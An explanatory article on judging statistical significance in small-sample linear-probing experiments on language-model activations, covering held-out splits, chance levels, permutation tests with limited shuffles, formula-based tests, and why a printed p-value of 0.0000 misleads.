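# Statistical significance in small-sample probing experiments: p-values near zero, held-out tests and reproducibility

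## What a probing experiment measures, and what its p-value refers to

A probing experiment tests whether a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict some property of a text from the internal state of a neural network. The network is usually a language model, which splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The researcher keeps the network fixed, collects its activations for labeled texts, trains the probe on them, and measures how often the probe is correct on texts it was not trained on.

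Researchers have used probes to look for properties such as deception, truthfulness and persuasion. Many of these experiments use about a hundred examples, and many report a p-value close to zero alongside the score. To judge such a p-value, readers need to know what the score measures and which event the p-value gives the probability of.

### From a prompt to a score

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports a probing experiment of typical size. It used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose weights are public, and 100 prompts, each a request with a mildly dubious framing. The model put off the task on 42 prompts, typically with a clarifying question, and gave a substantive response on the other 58. The experiment tested whether a probe could predict the type of response before the model had written a word.

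For each prompt, Jalal-Kamali recorded the activation at the last token, at every fourth layer. Each activation was a list of 8,192 numbers. Other language models read the response to each prompt and labelled it clarifying or not by majority vote. Jalal-Kamali trained a separate probe for each layer to predict this label from the activation. On unseen prompts, where guessing gives a score of 0.5, the probes scored 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onward.

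The probe was a logistic regression, the most common choice. It multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant so that the probe gives high probability to the correct labels of the training examples. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights (an "L2 penalty"), which keeps the probe from relying too heavily on any one number. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) indexes every probe by its layer and token position, which is useful because a probe at layer 20 and a probe at layer 36 are different classifiers with different weights.

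A probe can also use activations from the whole sequence. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared several ways of combining these activations, such as averaging them over all tokens. Their last-token probe consistently did poorly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it.

A good score shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but not that the network uses it. Jalal-Kamali then altered the activations directly to test whether it does.

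### A running example with 100 prompts

The running example is an invented experiment, somewhat smaller than Jalal-Kamali's. It uses 100 prompts, half with the property of interest and half without it. The model has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the same dimensions, and *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes probes on Llama's last layer (number 31, counting from zero).

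The researcher has one GPU with 24 GB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 16 GB, so it fits. The activations for one token position at all 32 layers, across all 100 prompts, come to about 13 million numbers, or only 26 MB. The experiment's size is therefore limited by the number of labelled prompts rather than by computing power.

The researcher trains on 80 prompts (40 per class) and holds out 20 (10 per class) for testing. A probe at one layer has 4,096 weights and a constant to fit to those 80 prompts.

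Samples of this size are common in recent work. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained their persuasion probes on roughly 100 conversations per class, which they describe as in line with other studies that use a few hundred examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used only 1 to 10 examples of the class they wanted to detect, because someone who monitors a model for rare misbehaviour may have only a few confirmed cases. They also tried 50 to 150, and they had far more examples of the other class, up to 1,750 in their spam task. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 labelled samples from the setting where the probe would be used, 16 per class, were enough to improve a probe first trained on synthetic data.

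Large probing experiments exist too. The one in *Latent Undertow* used 168,440 samples, and the difference matters for the next point.

### Why the training score is worthless here

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly. Suppose the probe in the running example reaches 100% accuracy on its 80 training prompts. This is no evidence that the model represents the property, for a reason that follows from simple algebra.

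When each label is coded as +1 or −1, weights *w* that make w·h equal the label for every training prompt must satisfy 80 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the 80 activations are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), these equations have infinitely many solutions whatever the labels are, and each of them puts every training prompt on the correct side. This is true even if the labels come from a coin toss.

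Thomas Cover proved the general result in 1965, and Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, restate it. Take *N* points in *M* dimensions, in what mathematicians call general position: every subset of at most *M* points is linearly independent. The number of ways to split the points into two classes with a flat boundary through the origin is

C(N, M) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose M−1) ]

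When *N* is no larger than *M*, the sum equals 2^N, the number of possible labellings. The 80 training prompts have about 1.2 × 10^24 labellings, and a linear probe can fit each of them without error.

We can usually expect real activations to be in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition and lists common distributions under which it holds with probability 1. It can fail in special cases. For instance, before the first layer has mixed any information between tokens, all prompts that end in the same token have the same vector at that token, so no probe on that vector can distinguish them.

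The count also shows how much training data a probe needs to avoid this problem. A linear probe can fit exactly half of all labellings when *N* = 2*M*, and in high dimensions the fraction drops abruptly around that point, from nearly all to nearly none as *N* increases. With 4,096 dimensions, the drop comes at 8,192 training examples. The probes in *Latent Undertow* were each trained on about 134,750 samples, far above this threshold, while the running example has 80, about a hundredth of the threshold.

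Jalal-Kamali also observes that with 100 examples of 8,192 numbers each, the probe will fit the training data perfectly "whether or not any real signal exists". A strong penalty on the weights may keep training accuracy below 100%, but even if the training labels were random, the probe would still predict them much better than chance.

Results differ on other examples. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares probes trained on real and shuffled labels to predict whether a model answers a medical question correctly. It measures their performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With real labels, the probes scored 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488,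 although the best single case reached 0.622.

### Scores on unseen examples

So the score has to come from examples that played no part in the training. The simplest way to do this is a held-out split, where the researcher sets some examples aside before training and scores the probe only on those. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used separate validation data to choose the best combination of probe settings (layer, token position and penalty strength), then ran that combination only once on the test set. If information about the test examples gets into training or selection by any route, this is called leakage, and it spoils the score.

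With only 100 prompts, a held-out split leaves few examples for training and testing. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the examples into *k* equal parts ("folds"), trains on all but one, scores on the one left out, and repeats until each fold has been left out once. The result is the average of the *k* scores. With five folds, the running example would have five probes, each trained on 80 prompts and tested on the other 20, and each prompt would be used for testing once.

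*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) used several texts about each event, and its five-fold cross-validation kept all texts about the same event in one fold. Otherwise a probe could have done well by recognising an event it had seen in training.

A score also has to be compared with the chance level, which is the score a classifier would get without any information from the activations. With two classes of equal size, as in the running example, it is 50%. Plain accuracy is misleading when the classes are unequal. On Jalal-Kamali's 100 prompts, a "probe" that always predicts the larger class is right 58% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracies within each class. This probe gets 100% on one class and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

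*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of chance level can matter. Some of its probes were trained to predict a digit in the result of a calculation before the model had written it. Their average accuracy was between 19.4% and 22.8%, which is about twice the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits at random, but below the 25.2% that a probe would get by always predicting the most frequent digit. The paper accordingly reports no evidence that a linear probe can reliably recover the digit. The 25.2% baseline is perhaps a little too strict, because the probes' training gave every digit equal weight, which pushes a probe away from the most frequent answer. Balanced accuracy would have been the fairer measure.

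### What the p-value is a probability of

Suppose the probe in the running example labels 18 of its 20 test prompts correctly. To judge whether this could be luck, we can use a significance test, which requires a null hypothesis, a statement of "no effect" specific enough to calculate from. Here the null hypothesis could be that the probe has a one-half chance of being right on each prompt, independently of the others.

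The test also needs a test statistic, a single number that measures how far the data are from what the null hypothesis predicts. The number of correct answers out of 20 can serve as this statistic.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. For example, 20 tosses of a fair coin have 1,048,576 equally likely sequences, and 211 of them contain 18 or more heads (190 with exactly 18, 20 with 19, and one with 20). The p-value for 18 heads is therefore 211 / 1,048,576, or about 0.0002. Probing papers often use a permutation test instead, which compares the observed score with scores after shuffling the labels, but the p-value is defined the same way.

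Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that calculating a p-value requires more assumptions than the null hypothesis, which the usual definition leaves in the background. Here, the calculation also assumes that the 20 prompts are independent of each other, that none of them influenced the training, and that the researcher didn't try many probes and present the best. A tiny p-value means that the data would be very unusual if *all* of these assumptions were true, but it doesn't show which one is false. If there is leakage, a p-value of 0.0002 may be calculated correctly but rest on the false assumption that the prompts didn't influence the training.

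People often misread p-values, even when they have statistical training. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants, of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. They found the same errors in every group, including statisticians and teachers of methodology. The studies differ too much to give a single error rate (a few even marked a wrong answer as correct), but the pattern goes back to the 1960s.

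A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't also be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.0002 therefore doesn't mean there is a 0.02% chance that the probe is guessing. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, rejects this tempting interpretation. Calculating the probability that the probe is guessing would also require knowing how plausible the property was before the experiment. If 990 of 1,000 probing experiments look for a property that isn't there, about 50 of those 990 will be significant by chance at a cut-off of 0.05. Even if the other 10 experiments all detect a real property, about five out of six significant results will be false, although every p-value is correct.

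A p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If a probe got 5,200 of 10,000 test prompts right, the same coin-toss calculation would give a p-value of about 0.00003, well below the 0.0002 from the running example. But that probe would be right only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for the probe in the running example. The p-value depends on both the accuracy and the number of test prompts, so a reader needs to see both next to it.

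The p-value also isn't the chance that the result will fail to replicate. Greenland and colleagues give the example of a result with p = 0.03. If the null hypothesis is true, a new study has only a 3% chance of getting a p-value that small. If the true effect is exactly as large as the observed one, an identical repeat has a 50% chance of getting a larger p-value. With only 20 test prompts, this second chance is lower because the two studies can tie. If the probe's true accuracy is the observed 90%, a fresh set of 20 prompts would give 17 or fewer correct answers, and so a p-value larger than 0.0002, about 32% of the time.

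## How probing papers report significance

Probing papers from 2025 and 2026 follow no common standard for showing that a probe beats chance. Some authors shuffle the labels a few hundred times to calculate a p-value. Others run a t-test on repeated training runs, and many give only error bars or the score of a probe trained on shuffled labels. These methods can produce very different numbers from similar data, so a reader needs to know which one produced a reported value.

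### Permutation tests

In the running example, a permutation test would start from the probe's real score, 18 of 20 test prompts. The researcher then shuffles the 100 labels among the prompts, trains a new probe on the same 80 activations with their new labels, and scores it on the other 20. Shuffling breaks any link between activations and labels, so the new score is an example of what the method produces when there is nothing to find. After many shuffles, the p-value is

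p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, and they keep the p-value from ever being zero.

Jalal-Kamali ran this kind of test on the 100 prompts that Llama had answered or put off. Jalal-Kamali measured the probe's balanced accuracy with five-fold cross-validation, and used a second cross-validation inside each training part to choose the strength of the penalty on the weights. This nested cross-validation keeps the scored prompts out of every choice about the probe. Jalal-Kamali then shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, 200 times at each of 20 layers. Reusing the penalty chosen for the real labels would have made the comparison unfair, because only the real probe would have had a penalty tuned to its own labels.

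The best layer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.866. From layer 16 onward, the real score was higher than all 200 shuffled scores, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005. Sixteen layers share this p-value, even layer 20, which scored only 0.74.

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, used a larger dataset of 636 short sentences. Each had one of seven ordered labels for the speaker's state of mind, from "collapse" to "unity", and a score from −5 to 5. Zhao trained one set of probes to predict the score and another to predict the label, both on the internal vectors of five models. Four of the models turn sentences into vectors for search and comparison. The fifth is a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from which Zhao used layer 24.

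Zhao split the sentences at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, repeated this 20 times instead of using cross-validation, and averaged the results. The probes for the score had an R² (the share of the variation in the scores that a probe predicts) between 0.632 and 0.791. For the labels, Zhao used weighted F1, which combines how often the probe's choice of a label is right with how many of that label's sentences it finds. It ranged from 0.568 to 0.715. Zhao then shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated all 20 splits each time. All ten tests, covering two kinds of probe on each of five models, gave p = 0.00498.

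Jalal-Kamali's 0.005 and Zhao's 0.00498 are both 1/201, rounded differently. This is the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can produce, whatever the sample size and however good the probe. The five decimals in 0.00498 show only that none of the 200 shuffled scores was as high as the real one. Both papers disclose this. Jalal-Kamali mentions that the real accuracy beat all 200 shuffled runs, and Zhao calls 0.00498 the minimum attainable value.

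Because the p-values are all at this minimum, they can't rank the models or show what the models add to simpler methods. Zhao's baseline, which only weighs how often words and word pairs occur, reached an R² of 0.444. That is far below the models' scores, but the baseline would almost certainly have beaten all 200 shuffles too, giving the same p-value of 0.00498. The histograms of shuffled scores in Zhao's appendix are more useful because they show how far the real score lies from the shuffled ones.

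### What to shuffle, and how often

A permutation test assumes that, if the null hypothesis is true, any label could just as well have belonged to any other example. This is doubtful when the examples come in groups. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) used groups of examples built around the same scenario, with four possible labels. For each shuffle, it drew a separate random relabelling for each scenario and applied it to the whole group, so all the "favors" examples in a scenario might become "challenges", for instance. Examples that shared a label within a scenario therefore still shared one after the shuffle. The test retrained the classifier on each of 1,000 shuffles and scored it on a benchmark whose labels stayed the same.

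With 1,000 shuffles instead of 200, the smallest attainable p-value drops from about 0.005 to about 0.001. Computing time is the obvious reason to stop at 200, since Jalal-Kamali's test already needed 4,000 reruns of nested cross-validation, 200 for each layer.

*Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training, avoids most of this computation by using least-squares probes instead of logistic regression. A least-squares probe's predictions on unseen examples are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of training labels, and the matrix depends only on the activations. The researcher can calculate the matrix once for each layer and division into folds, and then each shuffle of the labels takes a single multiplication. For two sets of 1,000 texts, 24 layers and 1,000 shuffles, the paper estimates about 10^11 operations, which would take seconds on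 a laptop. The running example, with 100 prompts and 32 layers, would need less than a hundredth of that. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression because its predictions aren't a linear function of the labels.

More shuffles don't always help, though. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) studied 200 generated texts, and the model's reasoning failed to converge in about 76 of them. It used five-fold cross-validation to compare the AUROC of a probe on activations with that of a predictor based on the model's behaviour. It tested significance with 10,000 permutations of the per-fold differences.

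Five folds give only five score differences. If the test swaps the two scores within a fold, as paired permutation tests normally do, there are 2^5 = 32 possible arrangements, including the real one. The one-sided p-value then can't meaningfully go below 1/32, or about 0.03. Running ten thousand permutations doesn't lower this limit, because it only repeats the same 32 arrangements.

### P-values from a formula

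Some tests calculate the p-value from a formula instead of counting shuffles, and can give far smaller p-values from the same amount of data. Jalal-Kamali's paper contains both kinds. After the probing experiment, Jalal-Kamali took the difference between the average activations of the two classes and added multiples of it to the model's activations while it wrote. On 50 test prompts, the model put off the task 20 times without this change, 43 times with the strongest change in one direction, and zero times with the strongest change in the other.

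Jalal-Kamali compared these counts using McNemar's exact test, which considers only the prompts where the outcome changed. Its null hypothesis is that each change is equally likely to go either way. The reported p-value for the rise to 43 is 2.4 × 10^−7, which is what the test gives if 23 prompts changed, all in the same direction (2 × (1/2)^23). For the fall to zero, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^20, or 1.9 × 10^−6.

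These p-values are thousands of times smaller than the probe's 0.005 and come from half as many prompts, but that ratio doesn't measure how much stronger the evidence from the intervention is. The probe's 0.005 is the smallest p-value its permutation test could return (1/201), and more shuffles could have lowered it by an unknown amount.

T-tests across repeated runs can produce tiny p-values too. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested whether 25 language models represent the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their probe was simpler than logistic regression. It subtracted the average activation of one class from that of the other and classified each sentence by which side of the resulting boundary it fell on.

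For each experiment, they trained the probe 100 times, usually on 1,600 sentences drawn at random, and scored each run on other sentences. They did the same with shuffled training labels. They then compared the two sets of accuracies using Welch's t-test, which measures the gap between two averages against the spread of the values around them, and adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

With this many runs, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a t-test. Suppose accuracy varies by one percentage point from run to run, and the real probes average 51% while the shuffled ones average 50%. With 100 runs on each side, the gap is about seven standard errors, and the p-value is below one in ten billion. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but they aren't, because they draw on the same sentences.

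Li and Kim guarded against this by also requiring the real probes to score at least five percentage points higher than the shuffled ones. They based this margin on a check where there was nothing to find, just before the word that reveals the error in many of their ungrammatical sentences. There, probes on single datasets scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above the shuffled level, differences smaller than the five-point margin.

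A probe counted as successful only if it met both requirements. In the first experiment, Li and Kim trained probes on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on 67 datasets, each for a different grammatical pattern. Probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. These percentages are more informative than a list of p-values, since nearly all of the p-values could have been tiny. The five-point margin probably ruled out more probes than the t-test did.

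### Error bars without a test

Many papers give an error bar and leave the reader to decide whether the score is far enough above chance. Authors differ in what they vary to compute the error bar.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the average accuracy of its probes over five folds, with the standard deviation across folds. The probes read the activation at the last token of a question, before the model starts to answer. The paper first compresses each activation from 2,048 numbers to 16, using a method fitted only on the training folds.

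The standard deviation between folds depends heavily on how many examples each fold contains. In the running example, each fold has 20 prompts, so if a probe's true accuracy is 80%, its score will have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points from chance alone. Some authors divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of folds to get a standard error, which here would be about 4 points. The same results can therefore have an error bar of 9 points or 4, and readers need to know which measure was used to interpret it.

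Repeating a probing experiment with different random seeds typically changes random choices, such as the probe's starting weights, but keeps the same examples. A small spread in scores across seeds shows that these choices matter little, but it doesn't show that the probe would do as well on new examples. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, averaged their probe scores over three seeds. They followed 12 probing tasks through the training of two models to see whether a signal in each model's training loss appeared before the steepest rise in the probe's score.

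It did in 11 of the 12 tasks for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. If every task were a fair coin toss, the probability of 11 or more would be about 0.003, and of 9 or more about 0.07. This rough calculation overstates the evidence, because several of the tasks concern closely related word statistics and aren't independent.

A standard error calculated over the examples comes closer to a significance test. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that image models compute for pictures of written words, without training a probe. For 60 countries, they checked whether the capital was among the ten words with vectors most similar to the country's. It was for 60% of the countries with DINOv3-H, a model trained only on images, with a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, and for 1.7% with an untrained model.

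Their table underlines every score that exceeds the untrained model's by more than two standard errors of the difference. This is roughly a significance test with a cut-off of 0.05, except that only improvements count. With 13 trained models and six measures, there are 78 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about two underlined scores on average if no model had learned anything.

Standard errors are also unreliable when scores are near zero. Several models found none of the 60 capitals, and the table lists their score as 0.000 ± .000. A standard error of zero is clearly too small, since a model with a true success rate of 5% would still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

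Bootstrapping is another way to get an error bar. The researcher draws many samples from the existing examples, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result for each. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) tested whether activations show which of an AI agent's actions depend on earlier ones. Its probe had an AUROC 0.039 higher than one that used only surface features, with a confidence interval from 0.012 to 0.063. The paper gives the probability of no advantage as 0.0025, which would be 5 of its 2,000 bootstrap samples.

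That differs from a p-value because the bootstrap resamples the observed data, where the advantage exists, whereas a p-value is calculated assuming the null hypothesis is true. *Excess Separability* points out that a bootstrap of finished predictions also leaves out the variation that comes from fitting the probe, which its permutation test includes by retraining the probe for every shuffle.

### Shuffled-label baselines without a p-value

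A common compromise is to train a probe on shuffled labels and report its score next to the real probe's, without calculating a p-value. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) did this at every layer of Gemma-4-12B in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*. They probed for features such as pitch, speech sounds and speaker identity in 4,620 recorded sentences. They used five-fold cross-validation and, where possible, kept all recordings of one speaker in the same fold.

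The gap between results with real and shuffled labels was often so wide that a p-value would have added little. When distinguishing the start of a word from a change of sound inside a word, the probe reached an F1 of 0.85 at layer 11, compared with 0.48 for shuffled labels. The standard deviation between folds was only 0.004.

A single shuffled run is less helpful when the gap between real and shuffled scores is narrow, because it doesn't show how much shuffled scores vary. A permutation test with only one shuffle can't give a p-value below 1/2. The variation can be considerable. Rahul and colleagues found that some of their shuffled probes for numerical features did much worse than the others in the deeper layers, so they put little weight on isolated results there.

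A method's name doesn't always show whether a paper reports a p-value. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* has a section headed "Permutation test", but it compares the scores of real and shuffled probes without giving a p-value. The average shuffled AUROC over all layers is also a slightly low benchmark. At each model's best layer, the shuffled probes averaged between 0.54 and 0.58, depending on the style of the text, which is still well below the real probes' scores.

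*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a "null test" that shuffles only the training labels and scores the probe against the real test labels. The test is meant to rule out the possibility that a linear probe could fit any target.

Other papers subtract a baseline score from the real score and call the difference selectivity. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained probes on 4,000 prompts, tested them on 1,000 others, and reported accuracy with the real labels minus accuracy with shuffled labels. Wang and colleagues also report selectivity, but their baseline is a control task, which gives each word type an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs.

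When researchers shuffle labels example by example, a probe can't predict them on unseen examples, so the baseline stays near chance. In the control task, a probe that recognises individual words can memorise their arbitrary labels and do well on a test set with the same words. A selectivity of 0.3 is therefore stronger evidence against memorisation in Wang and colleagues' paper than it would be in *Inside the Loop*.

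### What conferences ask authors to report

The main conferences leave authors a lot of freedom in how they report significance. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with every paper, where authors state whether they give suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under its guidance, authors should explain what the error bars capture (for instance, different data splits or starting weights), how they calculated them, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

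The NeurIPS checklist also asks for the type of hardware, memory and running time used for each experiment. It asks authors to disclose whether the whole project needed more computation than the published experiments, which could alert a reader to failed or discarded attempts.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish many probing papers, uses a responsible-research checklist to ask authors for the number of model parameters, the total computing budget, the hardware, how they searched for settings and which worked best. It also asks for descriptive statistics such as error bars, and for clarity about whether a result is a maximum, an average or a single run. This distinction is especially relevant to probing, because readers can easily mistake the best result from 32 layers for a typical one.

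Neither checklist requires a p-value or the number of shuffles used to compute it. A paper can therefore satisfy both without showing whether a p-value of 0.005 is an estimate or the smallest value that number of shuffles allows.

### Reported values side by side

The last step, printing the number, can also mislead. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a model's weights, rather than probes of its activations, to reconstruct how its training data changed over time, but it runs the same kind of test, with 10,000 shuffles. It reports p < 0.0001 for one dataset and p = 0.0001 for another. These values are consistent with counts of zero and one, each divided by 10,000 without the added ones in the formula. With the added ones, the second value would be 0.0002.

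Software that prints an uncorrected count of zero to four decimals shows 0.0000. The table's last row is an invented case of this, based on the running example.

| Paper | Sample size | Split | Test | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalal-Kamali | 100 prompts | Nested five-fold cross-validation | Permutation test, 200 shuffles per layer | p ≈ 0.005 from layer 16 onward |
| Zhao | 636 sentences | 20 random 80/20 splits | Permutation test, 200 shuffles | p = 0.00498 in all ten tests |
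| Li and Kim | Usually 1,600 training sentences per run | 100 random training samples, tested on other sentences | Welch's t-test against shuffled-label runs, plus a five-point margin | Success on 13.4% to 94.0% of 67 datasets, depending on the model |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | 60 country–capital pairs | None, because there is no trained probe | More than two standard errors above an untrained model | 60% against 1.7% for DINOv3-H |
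| Rahul and colleagues | 4,620 recordings | Five-fold cross-validation, speakers kept apart where possible | Shuffled-label baseline, no p-value | F1 of 0.85 against 0.48 for word starts |
| *Inside the Loop* | 5,000 prompts | 4,000 for training, 1,000 for testing | Shuffled-label baseline, no p-value | Difference between the two accuracies |
| **Hypothetical:** the running example | 100 prompts | 80 for training, 20 for testing | Permutation test, 1,000 shuffles, no correction | p = 0.0000 (0.001 with the correction) |

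## What a p-value printed as 0.0000 means

A p-value of exactly zero would mean that the observed result could never happen if the null hypothesis were true. No probing experiment can show that, because even a probe that guesses has some chance of labelling every test prompt correctly. The real value behind a printed p = 0.0000 is therefore greater than zero.

A p-value can print as 0.0000 for four reasons. Software may round a small number to four decimals, or lose it because the computer's arithmetic has limited precision. A researcher may run a permutation test with a formula that doesn't count the real labelling as one of the permutations. The test's assumptions may also be false, in which case the p-value would be wrong even if all its digits were printed. In the running example, the correct p-value could be about 0.000001, 0.001 or 0.03, depending on the cause.

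### Rounding

Suppose the probe in the running example labels all 20 test prompts correctly. Under the coin-toss null hypothesis, the probability of this is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, which is about 0.00000095. Software that prints four decimals shows this as 0.0000, as it does any value below 0.00005. It also prints 0.0000 for 19 correct answers, although that p-value is 21 times larger (about 0.00002). For 18 correct answers, it prints 0.0002.

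This rounding is harmless because a reader can recompute the p-value from the score and the number of test prompts. But that value is evidence only against guessing. A perfect score on 20 prompts is still compatible with a true accuracy well below 100%, as the later section on held-out test sets explains.

### Limits of computer arithmetic

Most scientific software stores numbers in double precision, which has about 16 significant digits. It often calculates a p-value by finding the cumulative probability, which is the chance of any result less extreme than the observed one, and subtracting it from 1.

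The largest double-precision numbers below 1 are about 1.1 × 10^−16 apart. If the true p-value is at most half that gap, the cumulative probability rounds to exactly 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives exactly 0. In the coin-toss test, this happens with a perfect score on 54 or more prompts.

Double-precision numbers lie much closer together near zero than near 1, so they can store the p-value itself. It becomes 0 only because the software subtracts the cumulative probability from 1. Statistical libraries therefore offer a survival function, which calculates the upper tail directly. For a normally distributed result nine standard errors above its expected value, the subtraction gives 0, while the survival function gives 1.1 × 10^−19.

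The survival function has a limit too. The smallest positive number in double precision is about 4.9 × 10^−324, and much smaller values become zero, which is called underflow. A coin-toss test would need a perfect score on 1,075 prompts for its p-value to underflow. Even then, the researcher could work with the natural logarithm of the p-value, about −745, which double precision can easily represent.

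With 20 test prompts, the coin-toss test can't give a p-value below 0.00000095, so the limits of computer arithmetic don't explain a zero there. They are a more likely explanation for a zero from a t-test on many training runs, such as the t-tests Li and Kim used to compare 100 real probes with 100 shuffled ones. If the real probes averaged 90% and the shuffled ones 50%, with a spread of one percentage point in each set, the p-value would be near 10^−260. A program that calculates the p-value by subtracting from 1 would return zero. Neither number would mean much, because the runs aren't independent.

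### A permutation test that leaves out the real labelling

When a permutation test in a small probing experiment gives a p-value of 0.0000, the formula is the first thing to suspect. Suppose the real probe gets 18 of 20 test prompts right and none of 1,000 shuffled probes does as well. Many people would calculate the p-value as *b*/*m*, where *b* is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one and *m* is the number of shuffles. That gives 0/1,000 = 0.

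*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why a p-value of zero is wrong. Phipson and Smyth wrote for researchers who test thousands of genes at once, and found that most permutation p-values in that field were too small by about 1/m, where m is the number of random permutations. Their derivation of the correct formula has four steps and assumes for now that no two scores are equal.

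1. Imagine shuffling forever. The share of shuffled scores that reach the real score would settle at some ideal p-value, *q*. If the null hypothesis is true, the real score is just another draw from the same distribution as the shuffled ones, so *q* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

2. For a given *q*, each shuffle has probability *q* of reaching the real score. The count *b* therefore follows a binomial distribution:

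P(b | q) = (m choose b) × q^b × (1 − q)^(m − b)

3. The researcher doesn't know *q*, so we average this probability over all values from 0 to 1:

P(b) = ∫₀¹ (m choose b) × q^b × (1 − q)^(m − b) dq = 1/(m + 1)

The result doesn't depend on *b*, so every count from 0 to *m* is equally likely. You can also show this without calculus. The real score is one of *m* + 1 scores of the same kind, so it is equally likely to take any place in their ranking.

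4. In this case, a result "at least as extreme" as the observed one is a count of *b* or lower. There are b + 1 such counts, each with probability 1/(m + 1), so

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

The formula from the previous section, (b + 1)/(m + 1), gives the smallest possible p-value when b = 0. With m = 1,000, that is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

The same reasoning shows how often b/m gives a false positive. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis whenever b/m is at most α does so for every count up to mα, rounded down. The false-positive rate is therefore

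(⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 20 shuffles and α = 0.05, counts of 0 and 1 both lead to rejection, so the rate is 2/21, or 0.095. That is almost twice what the researcher intended. The corrected formula rejects only when b = 0, for a rate of 1/21, or 0.048.

A simulation by permaverse, a collection of R packages for permutation tests, gives similar numbers. It generated 10,000 pairs of groups with no real difference between them, with five values in each group, and tested each pair with 20 shuffles. The uncorrected formula rejected the null hypothesis in 8.84% of cases and the corrected one in 4.32%. Both rates are slightly below the theoretical ones, partly because groups this small have so few possible labellings that a shuffle sometimes reproduces the original.

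### When the error matters

For one test with 1,000 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, the error hardly matters, since b/m has a false-positive rate of 0.051. It matters more at stricter cut-offs, because the false-positive rate never drops below 1/(m + 1). With 1,000 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.0001, a researcher gets false positives about ten times as often as planned.

Researchers normally use strict cut-offs when they run many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and no gene has any real effect. Each gene has a 1 in 1,001 chance of a zero count, so the uncorrected formula gives about 30 p-values of exactly zero. The standard Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which leaves these at zero, so those genes would look like discoveries at any cut-off.

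With the corrected formula, the smallest possible p-value from 1,000 shuffles is about 0.001. Multiplying it by 30,000, for the 30,000 genes tested, gives about 30, so no gene could pass. This is the right outcome, because picking out one gene among 30,000 would take about 600,000 shuffles.

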